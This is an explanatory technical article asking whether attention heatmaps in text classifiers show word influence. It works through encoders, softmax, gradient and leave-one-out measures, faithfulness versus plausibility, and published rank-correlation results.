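# Can attention weights in a text classifier be read as the influence of its input words?

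## How a text classifier uses attention, and what a heatmap of its weights claims

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers can sort film reviews into positive and negative, sort news articles by subject, or identify the hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes. Many contain an attention mechanism, which computes a number called an attention weight for each position in the text and uses these weights to average the vectors that represent the positions. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

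Since every word has a weight, developers often display a text as a heatmap, with a darker colour behind words that have larger weights. People commonly assume that the darkest words led to the decision, and in a hospital or a court they may act on that assumption. To judge whether it is correct, one has to know how the classifier computes the weights and what it multiplies by them.

### From the words of a review to an output

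*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows a heatmap of a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The word "waste" stands out, and the classifier scores the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Those five words are enough to illustrate the computation.

The classifier first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers looked up in a table with one row for every word in its vocabulary. In Jain and Wallace's film-review classifier, each row has 300 numbers. We write $e_i$ for the embedding of the word at position $i$. At this stage, "waste" has the same embedding in every review.

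The embeddings then pass through the encoder, the part of the classifier that turns them into hidden states:

$$h_1, \dots, h_T = \mathrm{Enc}(e_1, \dots, e_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words. Each position has one hidden state, but in most classifiers $h_i$ already mixes information from several words.

Next comes a score for each hidden state. The usual formula, additive attention, has this form in classifiers:

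$$s_i = c^\top \tanh(W h_i + b)$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ transform the hidden state, tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1, and the product with the vector $c$ gives a single number. Training sets $W$, $b$ and $c$ along with the rest of the classifier. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, describe $c$ as a fixed query that stands for "what is the informative word". In question answering, the query changes with the question, and the formula becomes $c^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q)$, where $q$ is the vector of the question. A plain classifier has no question, so $W_2 q$ is the same for every text and serves as $b$.

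A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(s_j)}$$

Suppose the five words "what a waste of time" have the scores 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 13.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the weights 0.08, 0.08, 0.56, 0.08 and 0.21, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The exponential makes a word's weight about seven times as large when its score is two points higher.

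The classifier now forms the weighted sum of the hidden states and computes its output from that sum:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta z)$$

The parameters $\theta$ belong to the output layer. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability when there are two classes, and into one probability per class when there are more. The output layer receives information about the review only through the vector $z$.

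Yang and colleagues apply this procedure first to words and then to sentences. Their network weights the words in each sentence to get a sentence vector, passes the sentence vectors through a second encoder, and weights the outputs to get a document vector. The classifier therefore has one set of word weights for each sentence and one set of sentence weights for the document.

### Encoders with and without context

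The encoder determines how many words can affect a single hidden state. Experiments on attention in classifiers have mostly used the following kinds of encoder.

| Encoder | How it computes $h_i$ | Words that can affect $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a projection | Keeps the embedding, or transforms each embedding on its own | The word at position $i$ |
| Convolutional | Applies learned filters to a short window of the text | The word and a few neighbours on each side |
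| Recurrent, in both directions | Passes along the text from each end and carries a running state | Every word in the text |

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, train classifiers of all three kinds on the same data. Their convolutional encoder uses windows of three and five words, so a hidden state can depend on up to two neighbours on either side. Jain and Wallace use windows of up to seven words, which extends this to three neighbours. For the case without context, Serrano and Smith omit the encoder, while Jain and Wallace use what they call the "average" encoder, which applies a linear projection to each embedding and sets negative values to zero.

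A recurrent encoder reads the text in order, computing a new state at each position from the current embedding and the previous state, $\overrightarrow{h}_i = f(e_i, \overrightarrow{h}_{i-1})$. A second network does the same from the last word to the first. The hidden state $h_i$ concatenates the two states at position $i$, so it can carry information from every earlier and later word. The function $f$ is usually a long short-term memory (LSTM) or a gated recurrent unit (GRU), both of which use learned gates to control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

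Classifiers that encode each word's context are somewhat more accurate. On film reviews with ten rating classes, Serrano and Smith's classifiers with a single attention layer over the words reached 49.1% accuracy with the recurrent encoder, 48.2% with the convolutional one and 45.4% with none. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the figures were 62.3%, 60.7% and 58.2%. The gaps are small, but a developer who cares only about accuracy will still choose the recurrent encoder, even though the classifier with no encoder has the clearest heatmap in the table above.

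### Attention in transformers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, an architecture for machine translation with no recurrent network in it. Attention there does the encoding itself, in a form with the name self-attention. From the vector at each position, three learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ meets the key at every position $j$, and the match between them determines a weight:

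$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, because long keys would otherwise produce large products, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position.

Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. It joins their outputs and projects them back to the original vector length. A residual connection then adds the layer's input to the result, so the new vector at each position combines the old one with what attention added. Finally, a small feed-forward network, with its own residual connection, transforms each position separately.

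Vaswani and colleagues used six layers with eight heads each in their encoder. For one text, that produces 48 tables of weights, each with a row and a column for every position. A text of 20 positions therefore has 19,200 weights, compared with 20 in the recurrent classifier above.

Classifiers of this type often start from BERT, a transformer encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained on unlabelled text and adapted to particular tasks by adding one output layer. BERT's input begins with an artificial marker, CLS (for "classification"). The final hidden state at the CLS position goes to the output layer, which computes the class probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). In BERT-base, the smaller standard version, that state comes from the twelfth layer (*MaxPoolBERT*, 2025). The marker does not correspond to any word of natural language, as *On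 Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) notes when it examines what the marker's vector contains. Anyone who draws a heatmap for such a classifier has to choose a layer, a head or an average of heads, and a row of the table. The CLS row is a natural choice because the class probabilities are computed from that position's final state.

### Where the heatmap reading came from

The practice began with translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) wanted to avoid compressing a long sentence into one fixed-length vector. Their system keeps a hidden state, called an annotation, for each source word and computes new weights over the annotations for each word of the translation. They plotted the weights as a greyscale grid, with the English words along one side and the French along the other. Where "European Economic Area"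 becomes "zone économique européenne", the large weights run backwards across the grid, following the reversed word order.

Bahdanau and colleagues took from these plots which source positions counted as more important for each French word. Anyone who knows both languages can partly check such a reading, because they can work out independently which English word "zone" translates. But Bahdanau and colleagues define the weight more carefully, as the importance of an annotation, and they point out that each annotation holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby. In reading the plots, they already moved from "this annotation matters" to "this word matters" without testing that step.

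Yang and colleagues extended this reading to classifiers, stating that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. They drew heatmaps of reviews, in which words such as "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible" stood out. They also plotted how the weight of the word "good" varies over the Yelp test reviews. It clusters at the low end in one-star reviews and moves upward as the rating rises, while the weight of "bad" shows the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that the weights respond to context in a sensible direction, but it doesn't measure how the output would change if the word were different or absent. On Yelp reviews from 2013, their network's accuracy was 68.2% with learned weights and 67.0% with equal weights, which suggests that the learned weights help the classifier as a whole but doesn't show what any one of them means.

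Yang and colleagues coloured each word in their heatmaps according to its weight multiplied by the square root of its sentence's weight, so that words in unimportant sentences would stay visible. The colour therefore doesn't show the word weight as the classifier uses it.

The best-known statement of the general view is from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), which says that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote these words as a summary of what the field believed, but the original sentence continues with a qualification that this holds at least for tasks in which the model aligns inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarization. A classifier produces one label for a whole text, so the individual words have nothing to align with. Li and colleagues proposed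 a different method, erasure, partly for tasks that attention does not model well.

The view that attention helps explain a model persisted. Vaswani and colleagues mention, as a side benefit, that self-attention could yield more interpretable models. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight a direct indication of how important a feature vector is relative to the others, and add that this can help explain how inputs relate to outputs. Their feature vectors may be the states of a recurrent network, so, like Bahdanau and colleagues, they move from weights on states to a claim about inputs. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes the common reading as the bigger the weight, the more critical the input element, and notes that the input to an attention module need not be the input to the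 model.

### The claim, and two measures of influence

A heatmap of attention weights implies that a word with a larger weight at its position had more influence on the output than a word with a smaller one. Serrano and Smith formulate a weaker version of this claim, about the vectors that enter the attention layer rather than the words. Because a heatmap colours the words, interpreting it requires the stronger claim.

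The claim is only about how the words in one text rank by influence, so a word with twice the weight need not have had twice the influence. The colour also doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the chosen class, because weights cannot be negative. Since the weights must add up to 1, some words receive weight even in a text with no useful evidence. The film reviews in Jain and Wallace's data average 179 words, so an equal share would be about 0.006 per word, and a weight of 0.05 is roughly nine times that.

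In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on how to evaluate explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify, but do not endorse, a further assumption behind heatmaps of every kind, that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. Ordinary phrases such as "not good" violate this assumption, because neither word has its effect without the other, and a separate colour for each word cannot show that connection.

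We can't test any of this without defining "influence". Most of the research, including the 2019 experiments that tested the claim, uses the same two measures.

Gradient importance asks how fast the output changes with a small change to a word's input vector. For a classifier with a single output it is

$$g_i = \left| e_i^\top \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial e_i} \right|$$

Jain and Wallace write the formula differently. They represent each word as a row of zeros with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary, and take the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that 1. The two forms are equal by the chain rule. The result estimates how far the output would move if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at its initial rate. If "waste" had the embedding (2, −1) and the output's derivative with respect to that embedding were (−0.10, 0.05),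 their dot product would be −0.25 and the gradient importance would be 0.25.

Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute the derivative of the output with respect to each word. The derivative then measures the word's effect through the hidden states and leaves out any effect it has by changing the weights. They chose this because a heatmap shows one particular set of weights, and they wanted to know how much each word matters with those weights fixed.

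Leave-one-out is easier to picture. Delete one word, run the classifier again on the shorter text, and record how much the output has changed:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x_{-i}),\, \hat{y}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $x_{-i}$ is the text without the word at position $i$, and TVD is a distance between outputs, defined in the next part. When the classifier runs on $x_{-i}$, it recomputes everything, including the weights on the remaining words.

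Li and colleagues measured the effect of deleting a word in another way, as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Their score can be positive or negative. In the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which is labeled negative, "revelatory" scores −0.90 because the classifier does better without it. The score is useful for finding the causes of errors, but it has a drawback for judging a heatmap. It depends on the correct label, whereas a heatmap is supposed to account for whatever label the classifier chose.

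Neither measure gives the true influence of a word, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. They use both because each has a definite meaning in terms of the classifier's behaviour, whereas an attention weight on a word has no such meaning until someone establishes it.

### Two distances between distributions

The total variation distance (TVD) between two outputs $p$ and $q$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

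$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Suppose the classifier gives the review a probability of 0.90 for negative and 0.10 for positive. Without "waste", it gives 0.60 and 0.40. Each probability changes by 0.30, so the TVD is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. If deleting "of" gives 0.89 and 0.11, the TVD is 0.01, so "waste" has far more influence than "of" by the leave-one-out measure. The TVD ranges from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs that put all their probability on different classes. With two classes, it equals the change in either probability.

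The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p + q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

Suppose a two-word text has one set of attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and another of 0.2 and 0.8, which average to 0.5 and 0.5. Each set's divergence from that average is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of these two equal values, so it is also about 0.19. If one set puts all its weight on the first word and the other puts all of it on the second, the JSD reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. This maximum is the same for texts of any length.

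TVD and JSD are on different scales. The change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40 has a TVD of 0.30 but a JSD of only about 0.06. Readers also have to check what an experiment compares, because Jain and Wallace use TVD for outputs and JSD for sets of attention weights, while Serrano and Smith use JSD for outputs.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. A heatmap that highlights "waste" in a bad review looks right whether or not the model relied on that word. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation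 may be the worst outcome there, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation shown to be faithful because it helps users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking displays and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Conversely, a heatmap that puts its weight on an odd word may be faithful if the classifier relies on odd words. Serrano and Smith similarly note that an explanation of a wrong output can still be faithful.

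The heatmaps of Yang and colleagues are therefore evidence of plausibility. Whether they are also faithful depends partly on what one asks of an explanation, as Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued against Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the heatmap with it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers must instead rely on proxies with differing assumptions, which may capture different aspects of faithfulness and lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fall short of perfect faithfulness somewhere, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the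 intended use.

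## Tracing a weight from the hidden state back to the words

An attention weight multiplies a hidden state, but a heatmap displays that weight on a word. How well the weight reflects the word's influence depends on how the encoder builds its hidden states from the words. The product rule of calculus shows what the heatmap leaves out by assigning the weight to the word.

### Two routes from a word to the output

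Before σ turns it into a probability, the classifier's result is the number $\theta \cdot z$, known as the logit. Since $z$ is a weighted sum of hidden states, the logit is a weighted sum too:

$$\theta \cdot z = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \theta \cdot h_i$$

The factor $\theta \cdot h_i$ is the logit that the output layer would compute from the hidden state at position $i$ alone.

Let $x_j$ stand for the input at position $j$, which is the embedding $e_j$ in a real classifier and a single number in the example below. If $x_j$ changes slightly, both factors in each product can change, because the encoder computes $h_i$ from the words and the attention mechanism computes $\alpha_i$ from the hidden states. The product rule separates the two effects:

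$$\frac{\partial (\theta \cdot z)}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} + \sum_i \frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial x_j} \, \theta \cdot h_i$$

The sum on the left is the effect a word has by changing the contents of the hidden states while the weights stay fixed. It runs over every position $i$, so if the encoder has carried a word into ten hidden states, the word's effect depends on ten weights. The sum on the right is the effect the word has by shifting weight from some hidden states to others. Jain and Wallace hold the weights fixed when they compute gradient importance, so their measure contains only the sum on the left. Leave-one-out includes both effects.

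Gradient importance also multiplies the derivative by the word's own input. With two classes, σ then scales the result by the same factor for every word, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For $\alpha_j$ alone to produce that ranking, everything else in the formula must either vanish or have the same size for every word. Three conditions together guarantee this:

- No mixing: each hidden state depends only on the word at its own position. Then $\partial h_i / \partial x_j$ is zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, and the sum on the left shrinks to $\alpha_j \, \theta \cdot \partial h_j / \partial x_j$.
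- Equal effect: every hidden state would move the logit by the same amount if it had the same weight. More exactly, the factor beside $\alpha_j$, multiplied by $x_j$, has the same size at every position.
- Fixed weights: the weights do not depend on the words, so the sum on the right is zero.

A heatmap may still rank the words correctly when a condition fails, because errors can cancel, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will.

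### How the conditions fail

Mixing occurs in any classifier whose encoder uses more than one word to compute a hidden state. In a recurrent encoder that runs in both directions, every word can affect every hidden state, so a film review of 179 words has 179 × 179 = 32,041 pairs of a word and a state it can affect. The heatmap shows only 179 weights. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing caused the trouble in their recurrent classifiers, where the weights belong to states that all the words may have influenced but the heatmap displays them over the original words. Transformers also mix heavily. According to *On Identifiability in Transformers*, a word typically accounts for about a tenth of the hidden state at its own position by the last layer of BERT.

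The equal-effect condition can fail even in a classifier with no encoder. Suppose two hidden states each have a weight of 0.3, and their values of $\theta \cdot h_i$ are −4 and 0.1. The first contributes −1.2 to the logit and the second 0.03, yet both words have the same colour in the heatmap. A hidden state with a high attention score doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the logit, because the score is computed from the parameters $W$, $b$ and $c$, while the effect also depends on $\theta$.

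Training does give the two some reason to agree. Working out the derivative of softmax shows how the logit responds to the attention score $s_i$:

$$\frac{\partial (\theta \cdot z)}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i \left( \theta \cdot h_i - \theta \cdot z \right)$$

Raising a score helps the correct class if the hidden state at that position supports the class more strongly than the weighted average does. Training therefore tends to move weight towards such states, which may be why so many heatmaps look sensible. But the gradient on the score is proportional to the difference in brackets. If the encoder has made all the hidden states alike, that difference is close to zero, and training does little to favour one set of weights over another.

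The condition that the weights be fixed fails by design, because attention makes them depend on the text. Softmax also makes each weight depend on the scores of all the words. In the phrase "what a waste of time", with the attention scores 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1, "waste" had a weight of 0.56. If a change elsewhere in the text raised the score of "time" from 1 to 2, the weight of "waste" would fall to 0.42, although neither its score nor its hidden state had changed. A word such as "but" could affect a decision mainly in this way, by shifting weight to the clause after it. Its own weight might be tiny, so it would look pale in the heatmap.

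### An example with three words

Take the review "an awful film" and a classifier that represents each word by one number, its evidence. A negative number counts towards the negative class. Only "awful" carries any evidence, so $x = (0, -3, 0)$. The encoder mixes the words in fixed proportions:

$$h_1 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.2x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.2x_3, \quad h_3 = 0.7x_2 + 0.3x_3$$

The attention weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With $\theta = 1$, the logit is simply $z$.

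| Word | Evidence | Hidden state | Attention weight | Weight × hidden state | Weight traced to the word | Traced weight × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an | 0 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0 |
| awful | −3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −0.36 | 0.66 | −1.98 |
| film | 0 | −2.1 | 0.7 | −1.47 | 0.25 | 0 |

The products of weight and hidden state add up to $z = -1.98$, which σ turns into a probability of 0.12 for the positive class. A heatmap would show "film" darkest, with a weight three and a half times that of "awful". But all of the −1.98 comes from "awful", because the other two words carry no evidence. The hidden state at "film" is strongly negative only because the encoder put 70% of "awful" into it.

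A word's traced weight is the sum, over all hidden states, of each state's attention weight times the word's share of that state. For "awful" this gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.66. The traced weights still add up to 1, and "awful" now has the largest. But "film" gets a quarter of the total, although it contributes nothing. Tracing corrects for the mixing of words in the hidden states but not for differences in the words' effects, so a word's traced weight must be combined with its evidence to give its contribution.

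Reversing the attention weights, so that "an" has 0.7 and "film" has 0.1, makes the heatmap look very different, but $z$ only moves to −1.62 and the probability to 0.17. A weighted average has to lie between the smallest and largest hidden states, −2.1 and −1.5, so the probability stays between 0.11 and 0.18 for any set of attention weights, and the encoder's hidden states already determine the predicted class.

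Without mixing, each hidden state equals the evidence of its own word. The original weights then give $z = 0.2 \times (-3) = -0.6$ and a probability of 0.35. Reversing the order of the weights changes nothing, because "awful" is in the middle and keeps its weight of 0.2. Exchanging the weights of "awful" and "film" lowers $z$ to −2.1 and the probability from 0.35 to 0.11, whereas the same exchange in the classifier with mixing moves the probability only from 0.12 to 0.14. Removing the mixing thus makes the output sensitive to the weight on "awful", but the original heatmap is still misleading because it puts 0.7 on "film", which contributes nothing to $z$.

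Without mixing, the derivative $\partial z / \partial x_j$ equals $\alpha_j$, so the weight of "film" measures how strongly the logit would respond if that word carried evidence. It doesn't measure how much evidence the word carries, which is what someone looking at a heatmap usually wants to know.

The example holds the attention weights fixed when words change, so it covers only the sum on the left of the product rule. In a real classifier, replacing "film" with another neutral word could change the attention scores. If the replacement reversed the weights, the probability would rise from 0.12 to 0.17, even though neither word carried any evidence. The example also fixes the mixing proportions. In a recurrent encoder they vary with the text, so derivatives taken from one text describe only small changes to that text.

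### Hidden states that resemble one another

On their own, the three hidden states in the example would give probabilities of 0.18, 0.14 and 0.11, all close to the final 0.12. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, looked for this pattern in trained classifiers with a recurrent encoder. They passed the hidden states through the output layer one at a time and recorded the probability each produced. In a sentence they plotted from a film review, most positions, including those of neutral words, gave almost the same probability as the full classifier.

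They also averaged these probabilities over the texts that the classifier labelled correctly. Most words in a text reveal little about its class, so if neutral words had neutral hidden states, the average should be not far above 0.5. With additive attention, it was 0.887 for short news articles, 0.712 for single sentences from film reviews, 0.625 for whole film reviews, and 0.568 for hospital discharge summaries, which average almost 2,000 words. Length may limit how far the evidence spreads, though the average was still 0.811 for newsgroup posts of about 164 words.

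Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, compared the directions of the hidden states instead. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine of the angle between each hidden state and the mean of the text's hidden states. It equals 1 when they all point the same way. In their LSTM classifiers and question-answering models, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. On film reviews it was 0.69, whereas randomly directed vectors in the same space would have scored 0.08.

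They explain why the weights then matter little with a geometric version of the argument from the three-word example. The weighted sum must lie inside the cone that the hidden states span. If the cone is narrow, very different weights produce similar sums, so the output layer produces similar predictions.

High conicity doesn't prove that the encoder has mixed the words, because the hidden states might also align if they share a large component unrelated to any word in the text. The cosine also ignores length, so two hidden states in the same direction can still affect the logit differently. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest only that the hidden states perhaps summarise the whole context, which fits another of their findings. In Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention weight, and in Amazon reviews they made up 10.5% and received 34.0%.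 It would be odd for a classifier to rely this much on punctuation itself. If the hidden state at a full stop summarises the sentence before it, a large weight there is reasonable, but the weight applies to that summary rather than to the full stop.

### Why an encoder spreads information

Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the classification loss, which depends only on the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels. Tutek and Šnajder argue that this does not push the encoder to keep each hidden state tied to its own word. The information from "awful" could stay at its own position, move to "film", or spread over the whole review. If the output is equally good in each case, the loss is the same, so training does not favor the first arrangement, which a heatmap needs. They also point out that an LSTM has a built-in tendency to forget, because its gates would have to stay fully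 open to preserve everything.

They tested part of this argument by estimating the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. They clustered the embeddings of 1,000 common words and, separately, the corresponding hidden states, then computed how well one cluster predicted the other. For sentences from film reviews, the ordinary classifier scored 2.32. When they added each embedding directly to its hidden state, which they regard as close to the best realistic result, the score rose to 5.06. For newsgroup posts, the scores were 1.57 and 4.35. The ordinary hidden states had therefore lost much of the information about their own words, but the estimate doesn't show where the useful part of that information went.

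Serrano and Smith propose that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words across many hidden states. In support, they observe that classifiers whose encoders use less context, or that have no encoder, generally changed their decisions after losing a smaller share of their hidden states.

Spreading information between words is also useful, for example in handling negation. A classifier with no encoder computes $\sum_i \alpha_i \, \theta \cdot e_i$, so "good" pushes the logit in the same direction even when "not" comes before it, because attention can shrink a word's contribution but cannot reverse its sign. An encoder can combine the two words into a hidden state that pushes the logit the other way.

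A translation model can lose quality when it represents source words without their context. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) describes transformers without an encoder, in which the part that writes the translation attends directly to the embeddings of the source words and their positions. From Finnish to English, the BLEU score, which is based on overlap with human translations, fell from 18.9 to 15.9. A single encoder layer recovered 1.7 of the three lost points.

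### Attention shifted by one word

A sign of the problem appeared in machine translation two years before the 2019 experiments on classifiers. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention weights of recurrent translation systems with the links found by fast-align, a statistical program that matches source words with their translations. For each translated word, they checked whether the source word fast-align chose also had the largest attention weight.

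The two agreed for 77.2% of the words from English to German, but for only 14.9% from German to English. Agreement ranged from 72.5% to 78.0% in both directions between English and Czech, and between English and Russian. In the German sentence that Koehn and Knowles plotted, the large weights appeared to sit one position away from the correct word throughout, yet the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation. They called the German-to-English result an outlier among their systems, but had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

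Koehn and Knowles note that the encoder uses the entire sentence to represent each word. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* builds on this and suggests that a system could learn the shifted pattern if its encoder passed the relevant information to neighbouring positions. A weight on the neighbour would then give the system information about the right word, much as the weight on "film" gave the classifier information about "awful".

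Removing the encoder did not consistently bring attention closer to alignment, as it should have if mixing were all that separated the two. The alignment error rate fell from 0.43 to 0.41 for German to English but rose from 0.43 to 0.46 for Chinese to English. These systems were transformers, whereas Koehn and Knowles saw the shift in recurrent systems, so the test of the explanation is indirect. Without an encoder, the attention weights were spread more evenly over the source words, apparently because attention now had to gather the context that the encoder used to supply. Even a weight directly on a word's embedding may therefore serve to collect context, as when a system attends to the subject of a sentence while translating its verb.

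Such a shift would be hard to notice in a classifier. If the weight for "awful" landed on "film", the display would look like that of a classifier that relied on the word "film".

### What to look up in a model

Interpreting a heatmap requires knowing what the attention weights multiply, which can be found in the line of the model's code that computes the weighted sum. They may multiply embeddings, an encoder's hidden states, a transformer's value vectors or, in a hierarchical classifier, whole sentence vectors. The code also shows whether the output layer receives anything besides the weighted sum. Some classifiers also give it the last hidden state of the recurrent encoder, and information that reaches the output layer this way has no attention weight.

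The next step is to work out how many words can affect each of those vectors. The table of encoders in the first section covers the common kinds, but some classifiers differ from them. In a recurrent encoder that runs only from left to right, each hidden state has access only to its own word and the earlier ones. Stacking convolutional layers extends their reach, so three layers with windows of five words reach six neighbours on either side. One layer of ordinary self-attention, as in BERT, reaches every position. In the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, the word encoder runs over one sentence at a time, so a word's hidden state can draw only on its own sentence.

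If the code is hard to follow, you can answer the same question by replacing one word with another of the same length in tokens, running the encoder again, and listing the positions where its output vectors change. If only the replaced position changes, that word does not mix into the others. If vectors change throughout the text, the weight at any of those positions may belong partly to the replaced word.

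## Comparing the weights with the measured effect of each word

The product rule shows why an attention weight can differ from a word's influence, but not how large the difference is in a trained classifier. Jain and Wallace measured this difference by ranking the words of each text by attention weight and by influence, then computing how well the two rankings matched.

### The procedure

For every text in a test set, they carried out four steps:

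1. Run the classifier and record its output and the attention weight at each position.
2. Compute the gradient importance of each word, keeping the attention weights at their recorded values.
3. Compute the leave-one-out score of each word.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the weights and the gradient importances, and then between the weights and the leave-one-out scores.

They then averaged the correlations over the test texts.

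Gradient importance holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out a word's effect on those weights. Leave-one-out includes that effect and gave similar results, so the omission alone does not explain the low correlations reported below.

The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of words is concordant if both rankings put the same word first, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs, $n$ words and no ties,

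$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Take a review of four words:

| Word | Attention weight | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| truly | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| film | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Four words make six pairs. The rankings put four pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders ("film" and "awful", and "film" and "truly"), so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. In general, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here.

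### Results for two kinds of encoder

Jain and Wallace applied the procedure to text classification, question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared a recurrent encoder with the word-by-word "average" encoder. The table gives the mean τ, shown as a range where it differs between classes or among the three bAbI tasks.

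| Data | Average words | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, word-by-word encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups, hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
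| AG News, business or world | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Hospital records, type of anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN, questions about news | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, questions about short stories | 8, 67 and 421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
| SNLI, inference between sentences | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

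A τ of 0.37 on IMDB means that attention and gradient importance put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On 20 Newsgroups the share is only 54% to 57%, although that classifier is accurate, with an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found.) For the review containing "what a waste of time", the τ between attention and gradient importance was 0.29.

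The standard deviation of τ was about 0.2 for the short sentences in SST and about 0.07 for IMDB reviews, so a heatmap of a short sentence may match gradient importance much better or much worse than average. Jain and Wallace also report that τ differed significantly from zero in 58% or 59% of SST sentences, depending on the class, but in almost every IMDB review. This difference is mostly due to length, because a long text has enough words to make even a weak correlation statistically significant.

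Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing causes the low correlations in recurrent classifiers, and the better results of the word-by-word encoder support this.

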